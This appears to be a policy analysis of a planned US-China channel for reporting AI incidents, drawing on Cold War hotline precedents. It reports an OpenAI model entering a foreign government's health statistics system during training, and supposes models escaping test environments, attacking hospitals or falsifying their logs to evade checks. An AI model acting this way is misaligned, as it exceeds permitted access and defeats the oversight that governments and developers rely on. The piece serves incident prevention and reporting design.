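In the following weeks, the two sides described the dialogue differently. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said on 23 October that the two countries should also discuss global rules and standards, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Bessent gave a more technical list in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the text the Treasury released, reports that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said the channel would let either nation promptly alert the other.

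Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day, Bessent first said their promise to keep humans involved in military uses of AI covered "any military decisions", and then said it covered major operations. The second version would leave out many smaller uses of AI, such as choosing which vehicle a drone follows.

The table separates the points that both governments have announced from those that rest on one side's account.

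| Point | Who announced or described it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments | Agreed |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Agreed, without public details |
| Another exchange in November | Both governments | Agreed, but without a date |
| A military memorandum on crisis communication | Both governments | In preparation |
| "Super intelligence" as the shared term | White House | China's list uses "AI" |
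| Warnings of incidents that threaten national security | United States | Proposed in September |
| Exchanges on testing models before release | Bessent | Expected |
| Joint work on global rules and standards | Wang Yi | Proposed in October |
| Humans in military decisions that use AI | Bessent | Agreed, by his account |

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had announced a date. The leaders' meeting fell in the same month, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session for officials afterwards.

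Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known agenda is mainly trade. AsiaOne reports that the leaders still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. The truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If it lapses, a new tariff fight could interrupt work on the channel.

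### What earlier warning agreements achieved

Governments have run warning lines for more than 60 years, with mixed results. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The next year, the United States and the Soviet Union installed a hotline. It carried only text, which gave translators time to work and kept either side from misreading the other's tone of voice.

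The hotline was useful during the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, when American and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to explain why American planes were flying towards the ship. Without that message, the Soviets might have thought the United States was joining the war.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. It is hard to know how much the agreement achieved, because any misunderstandings it prevented would have left no record.

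A false alarm in November 1979 exposed a weakness in the wording of the 1971 agreement, which did not clearly cover a country's own computer errors. A training exercise loaded onto an American warning computer looked like a real Soviet attack. News of the mistake reached the press, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Jimmy Carter that it was fraught with tremendous danger. An AI agreement could easily have the same problem if it lists only the failures experts expect and a model then fails in some other way.

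The launch notices that began in 1988 have the best record. Each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile, and states the planned date, launch area and expected landing area. The notices pass between the two sides' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which operate around the clock. Russia said it would keep sending them even after it suspended the New START treaty in 2023. They have probably lasted because they are routine, so sending one admits nothing, and because they reveal very little about the missile.

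A notice is still useless if it doesn't reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin.

The hotlines between the United States and China have the worst record. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China did not answer American calls on the leaders' hotline after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after a Chinese and an American aircraft collided near Hainan Island in 2001. The two defence ministries have a separate telephone link, but calls require 48 hours' notice. China left that link unused when Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and again when the United States found a Chinese balloon over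 its territory in 2023.

The equipment worked on these occasions. Chinese officials may have been unable to answer until their leaders had decided what to say. Silence can also be a deliberate way to show anger. Better technology would fix neither problem, so a new channel needs rules that let someone reply before the leaders have taken a position.

### Deciding what counts as an incident

Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning. One could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. The American proposal sets the threshold at national security, but governments define that term as they like, so either side could use it to justify withholding a warning.

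Elmgren and Koh, of the think tank IAPS, define an AI incident more precisely as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised, endangering life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. They also want the two countries to handle clearly hostile acts by a state outside the channel, so that it does not become a place for accusations.

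The last exclusion is sensible but hard to apply in the first hours, when it may be unclear whether an intrusion was an accident or an attack. The rules should therefore let either side report an event's effects before its cause is known.

A single threshold will be either too high to catch early signs or so low that duty officers stop paying attention, so Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers. The levels and deadlines in the next table are illustrative.

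| Level | Example | First message | Who decides to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | An escaped model is attacking hospitals abroad | Within 1 hour of discovery | The duty officer |
| Serious | A model entered a foreign government's system and has stopped | Within 48 hours of discovery | The technical agency |
| Routine | A model tried to leave its test environment and failed | In a monthly exchange | The technical agency |

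Who approves an emergency message matters as much as the deadline. If it needs a minister's approval, the government will miss the one-hour limit whenever the minister is asleep or on a plane.

### Choosing who sends and receives

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the channel with help from CAISI, the US testing institute. The State Department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and CAISI has staff who can judge what a model did and agreements with the main developers. The Chinese Foreign Ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. The regulator could also lead, which would get messages to technical staff sooner.

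Some analysts prefer civilian agencies for an incident channel because military contacts are usually the first to suffer in a political dispute. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would also include the armed forces. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. These smaller groups would agree on definitions, exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents.

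Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. But the maritime meetings they use as a model have been less reliable than this suggests. China cancelled them after Pelosi's visit and did not resume them until 2024. That is a reason to keep the military from running the line, but not to exclude it entirely, because its commanders may be the ones who decide whether an intrusion is an attack. A reasonable compromise is to let civilians run the line and require them to pass emergency messages to their own military within minutes. No such step worked in 1995, when Norway's warning of a rocket launch did not reach Russian radar operators.

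Neither government has said who would staff the channel. Bessent and He have led the talks, but the Treasury and a vice premier's office are poorly suited to receive a message about a model copying itself across servers.

Companies are also missing from the public plans. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, called this a key gap. A developer will usually be the first to know that its model has done something wrong, so the government usually can't warn anyone until the developer reports it. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that both countries' domestic incident reporting systems are underdeveloped. They would set up the channel anyway, because waiting for perfect reporting could take too long.

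### Sending a message that the other side can believe and use

A recipient who suspects a forgery may ignore a real warning, and a forged warning could start the crisis the channel is meant to prevent. AI makes this risk worse because a model can imitate an official's voice or writing, and a model that has broken into a government network might be able to send messages from it.

The 1963 hotline solved the problem with matching paper tapes of random characters at each end. Each country delivered the tapes for its own messages through its embassy in the other's capital. A message could be decoded only if its sender had the right tape. A modern channel could use digital signatures instead. Each office would keep a secret key to sign its messages and give the other office a public key to check them, preferably in person. Every message should also carry a number and a time, so that nobody can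 pass off an old warning as a new one. In an emergency, the recipient should confirm the message by calling back on a separate line.

The first message can be short, with details following over the next few days. It should state when the event began, which networks it has affected, whether it is still going on and what the recipient can do to protect itself, such as blocking a list of internet addresses. It should also state what the sender does not yet know. Elmgren and Koh point to existing incident databases and an OECD reporting framework that the two governments could use to write a common form.

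The sender can leave out the model's name, how it works and how capable it is. The missile notices are a good precedent because they state where a missile will land without describing its design. An American developer with an unreleased model would find it easier to report an escape if it could omit these details. The hardest detail to share is an unrepaired software flaw. The recipient may need to know about the flaw to stop the attack but could also use it to attack others, and Chinese law restricts who may pass such details abroad.

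The rules should therefore limit what the recipient may do with a warning. The recipient could use the information to defend its networks and alert victims, but not to publish an accusation, impose sanctions or look for ways into the sender's systems. Nobody can reliably enforce these limits, so a cautious sender will write each message on the assumption that the recipient will break them.

### Testing the line

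When the 1963 hotline opened, operators tested it every hour, and the Americans sent passages from literature to keep their Soviet counterparts alert to anything unusual. The tests were worthwhile because the cable did break, once when a Finnish farmer cut it with a plough.

Suppose a line fails twice a year and nobody notices until the next test. With monthly tests, each failure lasts about 15 days on average, so the line is dead for 30 days a year and has an 8% chance of being out of order when an emergency begins. With daily tests, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Each test takes an operator only a few minutes.

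Such tests show that the equipment works, but they would not have prevented the silences of 1999 and 2001. To prevent similar silences, the governments should separate acknowledging a message from replying to it. The duty officer would have to acknowledge each message within, say, ten minutes, and could do so without permission because they would not be taking a position. The caller would then at least know that the warning had arrived.

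Regular exercises can test the rest. Twice a year, each side could send a report of an invented incident and time how long the other takes to find an engineer who understands it. Elmgren and Koh also recommend routine exchanges when there is no emergency, so that the people at each end know each other and the channel stays in use.

Bessent has promised prompt alerts, but the two governments have not published the deadlines, message format, authentication method, limits on use or test schedule. They may have settled some of these points privately, and it would be reasonable to keep the technical details of authentication secret. They have less reason to withhold the definition of an incident, because companies need it to know what to report.

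### What would have warned Australia in time?

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

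At least two months passed between the breach and the warning. Australia is an American ally, so rivalry does not explain the delay. The next table shows how four possible rules would have worked.

| Rule | Does it cover the breach? | When Australia would have heard |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents that threaten national security | Probably not | Perhaps never |
| Report danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response | No | Perhaps never |
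| Report any unauthorised entry into a foreign government's system within 48 hours of discovery | Yes | Two days after OpenAI found it |
| The same, and check the records of every run with internet access within seven days | Yes | At most nine days after the breach |

The first two rules fail because they depend on harm. The model apparently did little damage, but it had entered a government system without permission, and the next model might do more. A rule based on the model's actions would have covered this case without anyone having to estimate the damage first. The breach belongs at the "serious" level in the earlier table, so nobody would have had to contact a minister overnight.

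The third rule works only if the developer discovers the breach promptly. A reporting deadline that starts on discovery would have been enough if OpenAI knew in June, but would have changed nothing if it found out much later. The fourth rule therefore requires the developer to look for the breach. OpenAI would check its records within seven days and tell the US government within 24 hours of finding the breach, and the US government would tell Australia within another 24 hours.

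The fourth rule is the best, but it has drawbacks. Developers run so many tests that they would have to automate most of the checking, and automated checks miss things. An agent might also delete or falsify its records. The simplest protection is to test models without internet access where possible, which leaves fewer runs to check.

The American-Chinese channel would not have helped Australia, which isn't a party to it. But suppose the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's computers instead. American officials who learned of it from OpenAI would know it was a training accident with minor effects, and might decide it fell below the threshold. Chinese officials would see an intruder from American servers inside a government network and could well suspect espionage. The sender should therefore judge how serious an event is by how it would look to the recipient.

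China might also have found the intruder before OpenAI did. The channel should let a government ask whether the other side recognises a model's activity, and require a first answer within a fixed time. Under the 1971 agreement, either side could similarly request information about an unexplained nuclear incident. Even a truthful "we don't know yet, and we are asking our companies" would be useful, because it would give the Chinese government a reason to wait before responding.

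### Why a channel was easier to agree on than limits

Each government would have to give up very little to set up the channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries need only accept that they share some vulnerabilities, and do not have to trust each other first. By contrast, Proposal C, the verified limit on training, would require both to slow down and admit inspectors.

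Both governments also became worried about AI at about the same time. The release of Mythos seems to have changed the Trump administration's approach to AI risk. In China, a national emergency plan issued in 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of the danger of losing control of technology. Elmgren and Koh think it matters that both sides are worried, because China has demanded concessions for joining earlier mechanisms. A government that wants the channel for its own protection has less reason to demand concessions for joining it.

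Limits on development would threaten both the lead that Trump wants to keep and China's chance of catching up. The incident channel does not affect either country's computing power, so it made sense to leave chips out of the talks. Proposal C would limit computing power, so it would be almost impossible to negotiate without discussing chips.

The governments could also announce a channel before deciding how it would work. A limit on training, by contrast, has to include a number, and each side's experts would immediately calculate who gains from it. Leaving the details open made the September agreement possible, but it also makes the agreement weak evidence that the governments would accept anything harder. Harjani doubts that the two countries will use the channel effectively and expects it to do little to reduce competition.

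Some supporters see information exchange as the first step towards limits. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts meet regularly without bargaining, and that they postpone red lines and restrictions on model releases until they have built a minimum of trust. This order is sensible for subjects that need trust, but a record of friendly meetings cannot replace a way to verify commitments.

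The events of 1963 support that caution. Less than seven weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not require years of trust-building first, because each side could detect such tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, because they could not agree on inspections. A limit on AI training would have more in common with a ban on underground tests.
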